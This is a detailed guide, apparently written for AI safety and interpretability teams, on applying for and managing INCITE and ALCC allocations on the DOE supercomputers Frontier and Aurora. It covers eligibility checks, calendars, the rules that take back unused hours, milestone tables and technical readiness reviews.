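The company might object to the conditions. OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) warns that sensitive projects share the machine with other projects, whose users may include foreign nationals. The system restricts each user to their own part of the machine. A project can reserve the whole machine, but every node then counts against its allocation. Users must delete sensitive data within 30 days of no longer needing it.

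### Export control and changes of direction

US export-control law restricts sharing certain technology with foreign countries and their citizens. Oak Ridge's export-control office reads each project's description and decides whether the law applies. Chris Fuson, in slides for the facility's users, divides ordinary projects into those with no restrictions and those with limited restrictions. Only the unrestricted ones can use the long-term archive and share data with other projects. A safety project that uses published models and its own open code will probably have no restrictions. Argonne currently doesn't allow export-controlled code.

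The review matters more for an exploratory project than for a fixed one. Under OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), the lead researcher promises to keep all work within the approved scope and to report any change so that the laboratory can reassess it. Moving from one layer of a model to another is presumably still within scope, but moving from studying flattery to studying cyberattacks almost certainly isn't. The simplest precaution is to describe the likely branches in the original application, including any that involve sensitive subjects, so that the laboratory can review them once and the team has less to report later.

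### Agreements and personnel checks

Every institution with people on the project needs a user agreement. INCITE warns that the award may be at risk if the lead institution can't sign in time. If a partner institution is late, only its own researchers have to wait. Large universities may already have agreements with both laboratories, but a small nonprofit probably doesn't, and its lawyers may never have seen one. The agreements also cover inventions. At Oak Ridge, the institution may claim ownership of an invention, but the US government keeps some rights to it. Before applying, the nonprofit should read the agreements and find out who has the authority to sign them.

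The laboratories also vet the people on a project. At Oak Ridge, all lead researchers go through the personnel access system, which may take 15 days or more. Other team members go through it if they are foreign nationals. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility says their approval takes 15 to 35 days after they return their information.

Argonne's times are harder to predict. Anyone who isn't a US citizen needs authorization under a DOE order and must submit a passport number, immigration documents and a CV, according to ALCF's *What you need to do*. ALCF's *Accounts and Access FAQs* gives a range of "a few days to a few weeks or months" for processing an extension of this authorization. Under ALCF's *Account Sponsorship Retention Policy*, Argonne must disable the account when the authorization expires, and the lead researcher must approve any renewal.

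A researcher's nationality can lengthen the wait. Berkeley Lab (2026), the DOE laboratory that hosts NERSC, asks for 60 days' notice before an appointment or visit by someone from a country on DOE's sensitive list. Oak Ridge and Argonne may take more or less time, but two months is a sensible allowance for these researchers at any of the three labs.

OLCF's general policy bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing Oak Ridge's machines, and bars other users from doing work on their behalf. The 2024 agreement for lead researchers leaves out Sudan. The agreement is newer, so it is more likely to be right, but a Sudanese researcher should check with the facility before the team relies on their help.

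These checks can take time that the team planned to spend on experiments. A team with members from several countries and institutions should collect its documents while it waits for a decision, and assign the first experiments to members who are likely to get accounts early.

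## Deadlines, waiting times and rules on using the hours

INCITE and ALCC each accept proposals once a year, and a winning team then waits five to eight months before it can start computing. After that, it has to use its hours at a fairly steady pace or risk losing some. Both constraints are difficult for an exploratory project, which may change direction during the wait and pause for weeks between experiments.

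### The yearly calendar

The table shows the most recent round of each program. The INCITE dates come from INCITE's call for proposals and from Berrill and colleagues. The ALCC dates come from the DOE Office of Science and the Department of Energy.

| | INCITE 2027 | ALCC 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | April 8, 2026 | November 17, 2025 |
| Deadline for new proposals | June 15, 2026 | January 26, 2026 |
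| Decisions | Early November 2026 (target) | By May 29, 2026 |
| Computing starts | February 1, 2027 | July 1, 2026 |
| Wait from deadline to start | About 7½ months | About 5 months |

Under INCITE's policies, the award year normally runs from January to December, so the February start is a month later than usual. The call still describes the 2027 awards as covering the calendar year, so a winning team should ask whether its hours expire on December 31. That would leave it 11 months to use them.

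No public list of INCITE 2027 winners seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Applicants hear privately first, so this doesn't mean the decisions are late. OLCF announced the 2026 awards on April 7, 2026, about three months into the award year.

The next ALCC call may be slightly late. Applications for the 2026–27 round opened in mid-November 2025, but in late November 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) FAQ still described that round. Until DOE publishes new dates, the safest assumption is another deadline in late January.

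Both centers accept discretionary applications all year, but neither publishes a review time. The best official guidance is INCITE's advice to request discretionary time at least two months before INCITE's own deadline, so that applicants can get access and run their benchmarks. Oak Ridge may decide faster, because OLCF says the council that decides on discretionary requests also reviews special requests from existing projects every week. However, independent referees also review discretionary requests, and the export-control and personnel checks can add several weeks. It seems reasonable to allow two to three months from application to first job.

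### A team with a new idea in July

Suppose that on July 1, 2026, a team thinks of an experiment that needs 300,000 node-hours on Frontier. It has missed the INCITE deadline by 16 days. If the dates repeat, it can apply to ALCC by late January 2027 and start computing on July 1, 2027, 12 months after having the idea. Under INCITE, it would apply by mid-June 2027 and start on February 1, 2028, after 19 months. A discretionary award could start by about October 2026, but it would probably provide less than a tenth of the node-hours needed.

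A team with an INCITE proposal ready on the day of the deadline waits about seven and a half months, and one that just misses the deadline waits a year longer. A team that has its idea in July faces close to the longest wait. For ALCC, the wait is about 5 to 17 months. A team willing to use whichever program comes first never waits much more than 12 months, as long as it can write the proposal in time. It also needs measurements of how fast its code runs, so it should apply for a discretionary allocation by mid-April for INCITE and, by the same reasoning, by late November for ALCC.

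A team can apply to ALCC and INCITE in turn without having both proposals under review at once. INCITE "very strongly" encourages applicants to reconsider applying if another program is still considering their proposal. ALCC decides in late May, about two weeks before INCITE's deadline, and INCITE decides in November, more than two months before ALCC's deadline. Two weeks is very little time to turn a rejected ALCC proposal into an INCITE one, so it helps to draft the INCITE version while waiting for ALCC's decision.

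ALCC awards start about a month after the decision. Oak Ridge's personnel checks for foreign nationals can take slightly longer, so some team members may miss the first days or weeks of the award.

A researcher's job may also end during the wait. INCITE has to approve any change of lead researcher, and it warns that a change may call the project's viability into question. A postdoc whose contract ends in 18 months is therefore a risky choice to lead the proposal, even if they are the right person to design the experiment.

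DOE has asked its science advisory committee to recommend changes to how its research facilities grant access, including "accelerated pathways", according to DOE Office of Science's *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee*. The recommendations are due in September 2027, so they are unlikely to help a team planning now.

### Which questions survive a change of model

Developers of open-weight models release new versions much faster than INCITE and ALCC award computing time. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a stronger version, Kimi K2 Thinking, that November. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. A count of releases for 2026 would depend on which models one considers leading, but applicants can reasonably plan on a version lasting about four months before its developer replaces it.

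At that rate, a model the team chose in July 2026 would be three versions behind the latest when ALCC computing started and four or five behind when INCITE computing started. By the end of a one-year INCITE award, about 30 months after the idea, it would be about seven versions behind.

The wait for an award matters most for questions about one model, such as how often it gives in to users who are wrong or whether a certain trick defeats its safeguards. The answers are useful mainly while people still use the model. A discretionary award or paid cloud computing is a better fit for these questions, even if a large award would allow a more thorough study.

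Questions about training usually last longer. New releases don't make the experiment obsolete for the team that trains its own 50 models to find out which data causes a harmful behavior. The same is true of a study of whether a monitoring method keeps working as models grow. New releases help a study of whether one mechanism appears in successive generations of models, because they add cases. An older model can even be the better choice, since the team can compare its results with other researchers' earlier studies of that model.

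Interpretability is somewhere in between. A finding about why one model flatters its users may also hold for its successor, but the team fitted its sparse autoencoders to the first model's activations, so it would have to train new ones and check whether the same feature appears.

A team can prepare for this by specifying a type of model in its proposal. It could plan to study the strongest open-weight model that is available on the day computing starts and has no more than one trillion parameters, plus one older model as a fixed comparison. The size limit helps keep the project within its planned node-hours. If the interpretability team had planned 90 days on eight Frontier nodes and then chose a model with two trillion parameters, it would need 16 nodes, which would either double the node-hours or cut the campaign to 45 days. A new model may also need porting to AMD or Intel GPUs, so the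 plan should include a few weeks for that. Reviewers are more likely to accept the switch if the proposal described it.

### How the programs take back unused hours

On two dates each year, INCITE and ALCC check how much of its award each project has used. The table shows what a project can lose. The ALCC figures come from DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. The INCITE figures come from OLCF and ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, and both centers use the same thresholds.

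| Program and date | Share of award used | Cut in the unused hours |
|---|---|---|
| ALCC, November 1 | Under 10% | 25% |
| | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| ALCC, March 1 | Under 25% | 50% |
| | 25% to 50% | 25% |
| INCITE, May 1 | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| | 10% to 15% | Up to 15% |
| INCITE, September 1 | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| | 10% to 33% | Up to 50% |
| | 33% to 50% | Up to 33% |

A project that uses its hours at an even rate will avoid a cut. Under ALCC, it would have used about a third of its award by November 1 and two-thirds by March 1, above the required 25% and 50%.

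ALCC has become stricter. In the 2024–25 year it cut allocations only once, on January 15, according to an earlier version of DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. The first cut now comes four months into the award, and the second is twice as large for the slowest projects. DOE emails lead researchers two weeks before each cut, and they must request any exemption at least one week before it. That leaves a week to write the request, so a team that expects to be under a threshold should draft it before the email arrives. DOE decides case by case, and a pause already in the team's milestone table would presumably be easier to defend.

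INCITE's cuts are more negotiable, because the percentages are maximum cuts and INCITE promises that a center's senior managers will talk to the lead researcher before taking any hours. The dates may cause a problem in 2027, because they seem designed for awards that begin in January. Unless the centers move them, a project that starts on February 1 will have only three months to use 15% of its hours and seven to use 50%.

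Argonne has its own ALCC rule, which conflicts with DOE's. ALCF expects a project to use half its award within seven months and deducts any unused hours beyond half the award. A project that had used 40% by the end of January would lose 10% of its original award. DOE's rule is more likely to apply, because DOE runs ALCC and its rule is specific to the 2026 allocation year. A team on Aurora can satisfy both rules by using more than a quarter of its hours by November 1 and more than half by the end of January.

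### What a pause can cost

Suppose the team training 50 models wins 600,000 node-hours on Frontier through ALCC, and each model takes 12,000. The team trains four models in July and then stops to study them. By November 1 it has used 48,000 node-hours, or 8%. DOE removes 25% of the remaining 552,000, or 138,000, which leaves the team with 414,000.

Over the winter the team trains five more models and pauses again. By March 1 it has used 108,000 node-hours, which is under 25% whether DOE measures against the original award or the reduced one. The team has 354,000 node-hours left and loses half of them, or 177,000. It can train 14 more models with the rest, for a total of 23 instead of 50. Because of the two pauses, it has lost 315,000 node-hours, more than half the original award.

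INCITE could take a similar amount. If the team had an INCITE award of the same size and used the same number of hours by May 1 and September 1, the maximum cuts would be 165,600 and 163,200 node-hours, respectively. The managers might cut less after talking to the team.

A smaller branching project is even more at risk of losing hours. The earlier evaluation of unobserved models needs 900 node-hours for its first stage and about 67,000 more if it goes on to retrain 20 models. If the team wins the whole amount from ALCC and has finished only the first stage by November 1, it will have used just over 1% and would lose about 16,750 node-hours, enough to retrain five of the 20 models.

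### How to schedule around the cuts

The programs count the hours a project has used by each date and don't penalize idle weeks, so a team can take long breaks if it runs enough experiments by each date. The team with 50 models needs to train 13 of them by November 1 to pass 25%. At 24 hours each, this takes 13 days plus queue time if the jobs run one after another. The team could still have about three months for analysis.

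The difficulty is choosing 13 experiments that will be useful whatever the results show. The team could train three models on all the data, to measure how much results vary by chance, and ten more that each leave out one broad category, such as fiction or computer code. It would study these in the fall and train another 13 by March 1, leaving out smaller parts of the categories that mattered. By then it would have used 52% of its hours, with enough left to train 24 models for follow-up questions it couldn't have planned at the start.

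This works less well for a project whose first stage is small, like the branching evaluation. That team would do better to finish the first stage before the award begins. A discretionary award of a few thousand node-hours would cover the pilot, which the team could run during the roughly five months between the ALCC deadline and the start date. If the pilot shows an effect, the team can start retraining models in July; otherwise, it can tell DOE early that it needs fewer hours.

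Narrowly missing a threshold triggers the full cut, so a team should check its total when the reminder arrives. If the 50-model team had trained 12 models by November 1, it would have used 24% of its allocation and would lose 68,400 node-hours. A thirteenth run would use 12,000 node-hours and prevent the cut. It is sensible to bring a planned experiment forward to avoid a cut. A pointless run would also work, but Berrill and colleagues expect teams to use their time for the proposed work.

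A team that pauses its work can also lose data. Files on Frontier's temporary storage become eligible for deletion 90 days after they were last used, according to OLCF. An interpretability team that saves activations in July and returns in November could find them deleted and have to use node-hours to regenerate them. To avoid this, the team can request an exemption from the deletion rule or copy the files to the long-term archive, where the standard limit is 100 TB per project area, about a tenth of the petabyte in the earlier example.

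Oak Ridge requires quarterly reports from INCITE and ALCC projects. It suspends a project's jobs when a report is one month late and its members' logins when the report is three months late. A team that loses a month this way shortly before a cut could also miss the threshold.

Some exploratory teams will run out of hours because an early result leads to a larger experiment. INCITE allocates all its time at the start of the year, but a project that has used its whole award can still submit jobs at lower priority or ask whether another program has time available. ALCC gives the hours it takes back from some projects to others, so a team with a strong result and little time left should contact the program manager around November 1 or March 1.

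### Renewals and the end of an award

INCITE and ALCC both make awards for up to three years. A longer award suits exploratory research because the team can run follow-up experiments in the second year without waiting through another full application cycle. But INCITE requires multiyear requests to be "exceptional" and to include milestones for the whole period, and it may grant only one year if the plan for later work is too vague. ALCC introduced multiyear awards for 2026–27, so there is no record yet of how easily its projects renew.

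A multiyear award still requires a renewal application every year. INCITE's renewals for 2027 were due on July 20, 2026. If that date repeats, a project that starts on February 1, 2027 will have less than six months of work to report. INCITE reviewers check whether a project has met its milestones, so one that spends the spring on analysis could have little progress to report. The ALCC application form has a question about whether a proposal is a renewal, which suggests that renewals have the same January deadline as new proposals, about seven months into the award and before the March cut.

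INCITE approved 19 of the 20 renewals it received for 2026, according to Berrill and colleagues. The true success rate may be lower, because projects need the program manager's approval before they can submit a renewal. When INCITE refuses a renewal, it is usually because of a lack of progress or a change of scope that means the project no longer meets its criteria.

A team with a one-year INCITE award has to submit a new proposal to continue. Under the current dates, the proposal is due four and a half months after computing starts. A team that waits for its full results and applies the following June would go a year without INCITE time.

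Oak Ridge has let INCITE projects that weren't renewed run for a thirteenth month. This could help a team finish its last runs, but it isn't safe to plan on, especially now that the start date has moved. When any Oak Ridge project ends, the team loses access to the compute nodes and has 30 days to retrieve its data. Oak Ridge deletes whatever is left after 90 days, so a team with hundreds of terabytes of activations should start copying or discarding them before its last experiments finish.

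## Writing a plan for research that will change

INCITE and ALCC both require a table of milestones and have outside experts score a written plan. A team that expects to change direction has to write a plan specific enough to score while leaving room for surprising results.

### What INCITE's reviewers score

INCITE used 109 peer reviewers for its 2026 awards. It assigns each proposal to one primary and two secondary reviewers, and the panel then meets to discuss, rate and rank the proposals. Berrill and colleagues describe the reviewers as senior scientists and engineers who understand computational science, and warn applicants not to assume that reviewers know their work. Many will know much more about simulation than about AI safety. Applicants can suggest reviewers, so a safety team should name some who know its methods.

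INCITE gives the reviewers for 2027 a questionnaire with five groups of questions, followed by a summary rating.

The first group is about merit. Reviewers judge the importance of the problem, the likelihood that a large allocation will lead to a high-impact advance, the originality of the work compared with other research in the field, and its broader impact. Safety teams should do well on importance and broader impact, but they may have more trouble explaining why a large allocation would produce the advance, because many safety questions depend as much on good ideas as on scale. Potential impact matters most in INCITE's decisions, so a project with an uncertain outcome can compete if the question is important enough.

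The questions about method are harder for an exploratory project. Reviewers assess whether the methods are developed enough to lead to valid conclusions, the algorithms are the most appropriate, and the milestones are clear. A valid conclusion can be negative, so the team needs a test that would be informative either way, but it doesn't need to promise a particular result. In the earlier example of a model that agrees with users who are plainly wrong, the team could suppress randomly chosen features as well as the suspected one. If suppressing the random features has the same effect, the suspected feature probably isn't the cause.

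The third group covers the team's qualifications and whether everyone is already in place. The fourth covers the need for such a large machine and the estimate of node-hours. The team has to justify that estimate for every experiment it might run. The last group applies only to multiyear requests. Reviewers judge whether the potential impact warrants a longer award, whether each year has clear goals, and whether the team has shown it can use the machine well for the whole period. An exploratory team will find a one-year request easier to defend, although it then can't apply for renewal.

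The definitions of the four summary ratings show how much uncertainty reviewers can accept:

| Rating | Method | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Very appropriate and well developed | Clearly defined |
| Very Good | Appropriate and sufficiently developed; may need changes or new techniques | Clearly defined |
| Good | Adequate but not ideal | Adequate but not ideal |
| Poor | Insufficiently or incompletely described | Insufficiently or incompletely described |

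A project that may need to explore new techniques can still get the second-highest rating, but one with unclear milestones can get the third-highest at best. A team should therefore say which methods might fail and specify what it will test and when. The top rating also covers research that "points to a new area of research", which could help a safety team if its methods are mature enough.

### How proposals fared in 2026

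Berrill and colleagues report that INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026 (OLCF reports 143) and made 75 awards. Of the 122 new proposals, 56 (46%) won time.

Reviewers considered 88% of the proposals, or about 125, meritorious. If all the winners were in that group, about 50 meritorious proposals received nothing. The difficulty is therefore ranking above other good proposals, and losing a few marks for an unsettled method could decide the outcome.

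New applicants also did better than usual that year. According to INCITE's policies, last revised in December 2024, only the top quarter to third of new proposals have historically won awards. A team should probably plan on a success rate between that and 46%.

INCITE judges proposals in its early-career track by the same scientific and technical criteria as other proposals, and only the awards committee considers them separately. Applicants add a paragraph on how the project fits their five-year research and career goals. Reviewers rated 33 of the 37 early-career proposals for 2026 as meritorious. The 13 winners (14 by OLCF's count) received 16% of INCITE's time, well above the 10% it sets aside, so some of them probably would have won without special consideration. The ten with time on Frontier received sizable awards, averaging about 700,000 node-hours each and totaling 19% of INCITE's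 hours there.

These figures can't be used to predict how a safety proposal would do. They aren't broken down by field, so it isn't clear how many safety teams applied, if any. Many applicants had probably used large supercomputers for years, so a safety team applying for the first time may have a lower chance than the average. Its unusual subject could help it on originality or leave reviewers unsure how to judge it.

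### The narrative and the milestone table

The main part of an INCITE proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages, including charts but not references. INCITE suggests about four pages on the significance of the research, six on objectives and milestones, and five on technical details, including the planned runs and evidence that the code performs well. Applicants can't include web links to supporting information or attach letters of support, so a safety team can't rely on an online demonstration or an endorsement from an AI company.

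The page limit is tight for a project whose second half could go in several directions. If both have six pages for their objectives, a physicist can use all six on one campaign, while a safety researcher may have to explain three, each of which will look less developed.

The milestone table is outside the page limit, so it is a good place for this detail. INCITE won't accept a proposal for review without the table. For each milestone, it must list the node-hours, temporary and archival storage, software, tasks, any dependencies on other milestones, and start and completion dates. A large request needs enough milestones for reviewers to assess the planned work.

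INCITE's dependencies column is the most useful for an exploratory team, which can use it to say that one experiment will go ahead only if an earlier test gives a certain result. The column is presumably meant for cases such as a production run that can't begin until the code is ready, but it works for both.

### The AI panel and proposals with several parts

Berrill and colleagues don't explain when the separate data and AI panel reads a proposal, or how much its opinion counts compared with the main science panel's. INCITE encourages applicants to identify work with a substantial AI component, and a safety team should do so because reviewers who know machine learning won't need terms like "activation" explained at length.

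Reviewers may expect AI to serve some other science, but INCITE's guidance also covers methodological advances in data science that need INCITE's supercomputers. A better way to find features inside large models would fit. A survey of how often six models lie would be harder to present as a methodological advance, even if it mattered more for safety.

INCITE's rule against umbrella proposals, described earlier for teams applying together, could also affect a single team whose research branches look unrelated. For example, if one branch studies features inside trained models and another retrains models on different data, a reviewer may see two projects unless the proposal explains that both look for the cause of the same behavior.

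In the management plan, INCITE asks how a project's leaders will allocate time to individuals or subgroups, so the team can state there who will judge the first results, on what date, and which subgroup will then get the hours. The plan is usually one or two pages and doesn't count toward the 15-page limit.

INCITE encourages "community" proposals, in which a research community agrees on a strategy for a very large problem. Interpretability researchers would currently find it difficult to agree on one because they disagree about which methods are worth scaling up.

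### How much a project can change after it wins

Berrill and colleagues warn that reviewers have "downgraded proposals" that lacked a well-thought-out plan for using the allocation. A request for 600,000 node-hours to "explore deception in language models", with the experiments to be chosen later, would almost certainly fail.

The same guidance allows some exploration, since applicants can budget for development work as well as the exploratory runs described earlier. INCITE asks when the team will do the development work, which milestones depend on it and how they will validate it. A safety team could use this part of the budget to compare several sparse autoencoder designs before choosing one, but couldn't reasonably use it to find a research question.

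INCITE also expects some projects to change. It tracks changes of scope partly through the milestone table, and teams on multiyear projects have to explain them when they apply for renewal. INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* call for achievements "planned or unplanned" and any new investigations prompted by the results. The team updates the status of each original milestone, marks additional ones as "New", and should discuss any significant change with the program manager before submitting the renewal application.

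INCITE (2026) tells renewal reviewers that it typically grants a second year unless the project has significantly changed scope or is unlikely to use the machine successfully in the time proposed. Reviewers assess whether the team made a "reasonable attempt" to meet its milestones and, if it missed them, whether the project should continue anyway. A completed experiment with a negative result should count as a reasonable attempt, since the team did what it proposed.

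A significant change in direction removes much of the advantage of a renewal. The reviewers then reassess the project's merit, method and personnel, which are most of what they judged in the original proposal. They rate renewals on the same four-level scale as new proposals. If the new direction needs different software, the team has to supply new performance data for that software.

INCITE doesn't define "significant change." The term surely covers a switch from interpretability to cybersecurity but not a decision to study a different layer of the same model. A switch from studying features to studying training data is harder to classify, but easier to defend if the original proposal listed both as ways to answer the same question.

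A team with a one-year award has no renewal in which to explain why its plan changed, so it is safest to contact the program manager as soon as a result makes the plan obsolete.

### ALCC's preference for risky research

ALCC favors high-risk, high-payoff work, but it requires much the same plan as INCITE. The Department of Energy's *2026 ALCC New Project Narrative template* has the same 15-page limit and nearly the same wording on milestones, which must be detailed enough for someone to assess each year's progress. Applicants must give a "clear, detailed explanation" of how they calculated the node-hours. They must also give a specific justification for more than 500 TB of temporary storage. That threshold is half of INCITE's and could affect an interpretability team that saves activations.

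Applicants also describe how quickly they expect to use their hours, and whether evenly or in peaks. An exploratory team that plans to pause for analysis can say so in this part of the template, before the award begins.

The programs may differ more in their scoring. The Department of Energy's most recent published review questions for ALCC, from 2020, include an optional one on how a project's potential balances against its risks. The ALCC score definitions don't mention milestones, whereas INCITE uses milestones to define every rating. As at INCITE, a project in ALCC's second-highest group may need to explore new techniques.

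Another of the 2020 questions is what the project could accomplish with fewer hours. A staged plan suits this question because the team can say how much computing it needs to reach the first decision.

These questions are old, and DOE may have changed them. If reviewers still see similar questions, ALCC is a somewhat better place for a plan with branches. But well-designed branches won't help much if no DOE program manager wants the answer.

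### A change of direction at Google DeepMind

An interpretability plan can quickly become obsolete. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders before testing whether they were useful for a practical task. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy and colleagues described the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

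The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared detectors built on autoencoder features with linear probes, which are much simpler and take a weighted sum of a model's activations. The probes did better, especially on prompts unlike the ones used to build the detectors. Partly because of this, the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

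Smith and colleagues still expected to use autoencoders as one tool among several, and Google DeepMind released a large new set of them, Gemma Scope 2, that December.

Suppose a team with similar plans had won a three-year INCITE award starting in January 2025. It would have written its proposal by June 2024. Its table might have included autoencoders for some layers of a 70-billion-parameter model in the first year, autoencoders for every layer of a 400-billion-parameter model in the second, and a monitoring system built on them in the third. The negative result would have arrived in the third month and removed much of the reason for the work planned for the last two years.

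The team could have explained this in its renewal application that summer. It had run a careful test and learned something important, so reviewers might well have agreed with the change. But the better method needed too little compute to justify renewing the allocation.

Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter per token. To build a probe for the 400-billion-parameter model, the team might run the model on 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or roughly three node-hours on Frontier at the speed assumed earlier. Even a thousand such experiments would use about 3,000 node-hours, far below INCITE's guideline of about 165,000 for a request on Frontier.

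The project's new scope would then no longer have met INCITE's criteria, which is one of the usual reasons for refusing a renewal. The team would have been right to change direction, even if INCITE then rightly gave the time to someone else. But the team might have been tempted to keep training autoencoders because it had the computing hours.

The wording of the milestones would also have mattered. "Train autoencoders on every layer" becomes pointless if autoencoders disappoint, but researchers could still use a probe to meet the milestone "Find which internal measurements best detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts."

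### An example table for an interpretability project

Suppose a team asks for one year on Frontier to study why open-weight models agree with users who are plainly wrong. The team has two fixed questions: what causes the behavior, and does the same cause predict how models outside the study behave? The table below gives a possible plan, with illustrative node-hours. A real milestone table would also list storage, software and exact dates.

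| Months | Work | Calculation (nodes × hours × runs) | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Train 100 sparse autoencoders on two large models | 64 × 24 × 100 | 153,600 |
| 4 | Run 200 tests that suppress individual features | 16 × 5 × 200 | 16,000 |
| End of 4 | Decision 1: does suppressing a feature at least halve wrong agreement, when suppressing random features doesn't? | – | – |
| 5–8 | If yes in both models: repeat the search in eight more | 64 × 24 × 160 | 245,760 |
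| 5–8 | If no in both models: train 20 small models on different data | 500 × 24 × 20 | 240,000 |
| 5–8 | If yes in only one: search four more models and train ten small ones | 64 × 24 × 80, plus 500 × 24 × 10 | 242,880 |
| End of 8 | Decision 2: does the suspected cause explain most of the differences between the models tested? | – | – |
| 9–11 | If yes: train ten small models in ways meant to remove the cause | 500 × 24 × 10 | 120,000 |
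| 9–11 | If no: search other layers of four models | 64 × 24 × 80 | 122,880 |
| 12 | Test the best explanation on ten new models | 32 × 75 × 10 | 24,000 |

The team will follow only one branch after each decision. The largest path takes 562,240 node-hours and the smallest 553,600. With the 15% margin used earlier, the request comes to about 647,000, a little under the median INCITE award on Frontier for 2026. All the rows add up to almost 1.2 million, so the team has to explain its total. Otherwise, a reviewer could think the team had made a mistake or was padding the request.

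The team chose the number of models in each branch so that the branches would use about the same amount of compute. It also scheduled a large block of work first, so by the end of the fourth month it will have used 26% of its allocation, just enough to avoid ALCC's November cut.

### Whether reviewers would accept it

The table would provide most of the information INCITE's form requires. Each milestone has a purpose and an estimate, and the decision rules show that the team has planned what to do if its favorite idea fails. If the awards committee granted only half the requested hours, the team could still reach the first decision, complete about half of the branch it chose and run the final test.

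A skeptical reviewer could reply that the proposal is premature, because the team doesn't yet know whether suppressing a feature works, and the answer determines how it will use most of the allocation. On this view, the team should find out first and then propose the right experiment. INCITE sometimes decides that a project isn't technically ready and suggests a preliminary award, typically through the discretionary program, before the team reapplies.

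This objection is strong, and the team should deal with it before applying. Ten autoencoders on one model and 50 suppression tests would take 19,360 node-hours, which fits a typical discretionary award at Oak Ridge. If suppression works in that model, the proposal can drop the "no in both models" branch and has one fewer campaign to explain. If it doesn't work, the proposal can drop the "yes in both" branch instead.

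Even after a pilot, the team would need separate software and performance data for autoencoders and for training models. A reviewer may also notice that the branches require different expertise. In 15 pages, a team can probably explain at most two branches after each decision properly. With five or six, the reviewer would be right to think that the team had not yet chosen a project.

### Whether it would distort the research

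The most artificial part of the table is that every branch uses about the same amount of compute. This makes the budget easy to defend, but there is no scientific reason for a positive result and a negative one to need equally large experiments. A team that needed only two more models to settle the question might study eight because the table budgets for eight.

The table also covers only surprises the team could imagine when it applied. The Google DeepMind result would have been hard to fit in, since the successful alternative used very little computing. A team that has spent months preparing software for a supercomputer has a reason to prefer experiments that need one.

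A good argument on the other side is that researchers find it hard to give up a method after putting work into it. A team that has used 153,600 node-hours on autoencoders may see a 20% fall in wrong agreement as encouraging. If it had written down a threshold of 50% in advance, it would have to explain why it was continuing. Clinical researchers register their main outcomes before a trial for much the same reason. If the threshold turns out to be poor, the team can say so openly and change it.

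The table seems worth having when the team is unsure which of a few known experiments should come next. It is much less suitable when the team isn't sure that its basic method works, or when a good idea could replace the whole campaign. That kind of research needs a smaller award with fewer commitments.

The team could reduce the distortion by comparing its features with a simpler method in month 4. This method averages the model's activations when it wrongly agrees, subtracts the average when it doesn't, and suppresses the difference. The comparison would take a few node-hours. The table could then include a rule that if the simpler method works as well, the team will train no more autoencoders and will give back the hours it no longer needs. INCITE and ALCC can both reassign unused time, so they would lose little under this rule. The team should include the comparison in the pilot, because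 a reviewer might ask why it wasn't done before the team requested 647,000 node-hours.

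## Passing the technical assessment

INCITE's technical assessment is separate from its peer review. Computational experts, including staff from both facilities, check whether each project needs Frontier or Aurora and can use it well. The awards committee uses their findings to decide which of the top-ranked proposals are ready, so a strong proposal can be rejected because of a poor assessment.

Under INCITE's policies, at least one assessor from each facility reads every proposal, and the assessors may send the lead researcher questions about anything vague. The team should answer quickly and fully, because it can appeal a decision only for procedural or clerical errors. Applicants receive both technical reports with the decision, so a rejected team can see what to fix before reapplying.

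### What the assessors look for

INCITE publishes the form its assessors use. The 2026 and 2027 forms have the same questions and ratings, except that the 2026 form includes Polaris, so a team can start preparing before the next call opens.

The assessors first determine why the project needs the machine. They then check how efficiently the code runs, whether the estimates of time and storage are reasonable, who is responsible for the code's performance, and how soon the project could begin production runs (the runs that produce its results). A team that asks for both machines must justify each one.

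Projects on either machine are expected to use the GPUs. INCITE asks for evidence of how much faster the code runs on GPUs than on CPUs, and for an explanation if the code can't use every GPU in a node. Safety researchers' code almost always uses GPUs, but it may leave them idle. For example, an AI agent under evaluation may spend most of its time waiting for programs it has written to finish running. If the model generates text for 15 minutes of each hour, the project wastes three-quarters of its GPU time. Running several agents on the same copy of the model would use some of this idle time.

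Berrill and colleagues say that assessors look favorably on teams that include the developers of their software, although INCITE doesn't require it. A safety team could name the engineer who ported its code and say how much of their time the project will get. It could also recruit a maintainer of one of the main software packages it uses.

The assessors then choose one of five ratings:

| Rating | Need for INCITE | State of the code | Time until it computes efficiently |
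|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | The work is impossible without it | Optimized and demonstrated at scale on the requested machine | None |
| Mostly Ready | The work is impossible without it | Very likely to run efficiently at scale | Within 1 month |
| Approaching Ready | The work may be impossible without it | Several minor problems | Under 3 months |
| Less Than Ready or Aspects Not Appropriate | The work may not need it | Significant problems | At least 6 months |
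| Not Ready or Not Appropriate | The work doesn't need it | Can't run efficiently at scale, with no plan to fix this | – |

A team that has tested its code only on NVIDIA GPUs can get the second rating at best, because the first requires a demonstration on the requested machine. The third rating may be enough for an award, but it is risky under the current calendar. A project that starts on February 1 and takes almost three months to get its code working will have used very little of its allocation by May 1, when it could lose up to 30% of its hours.

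Exploratory projects have an extra problem because their later branches may need different software from the first stage. The interpretability plan in the previous section begins with sparse autoencoders and may switch to training small models in month 5. The assessors give one rating for the whole project, so a branch that still needs months of porting could presumably lower it. INCITE bases its readiness ratings on benchmarks "and/or proposed development plans", so the team could submit one for the later code. But a short test of the code for both stages would be more convincing.

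### Two ways to show a need for the machine

A project can show that it needs the machine by using about 20% of its nodes for production runs, which is 1,972 nodes on Frontier or 2,125 on Aurora. It can also show that it has a specific need for memory, storage or speed that it can't meet elsewhere.

According to INCITE's instructions, the 20% can refer to memory, network or disk instead of computing. This is unlikely to help a safety team. A fifth of Frontier's GPU memory is about 1,000 TB, while training a trillion-parameter model takes around 16 TB by the earlier estimate. A fifth of Frontier's main file system is 140 petabytes, about 140 times what the activations in the earlier example need.

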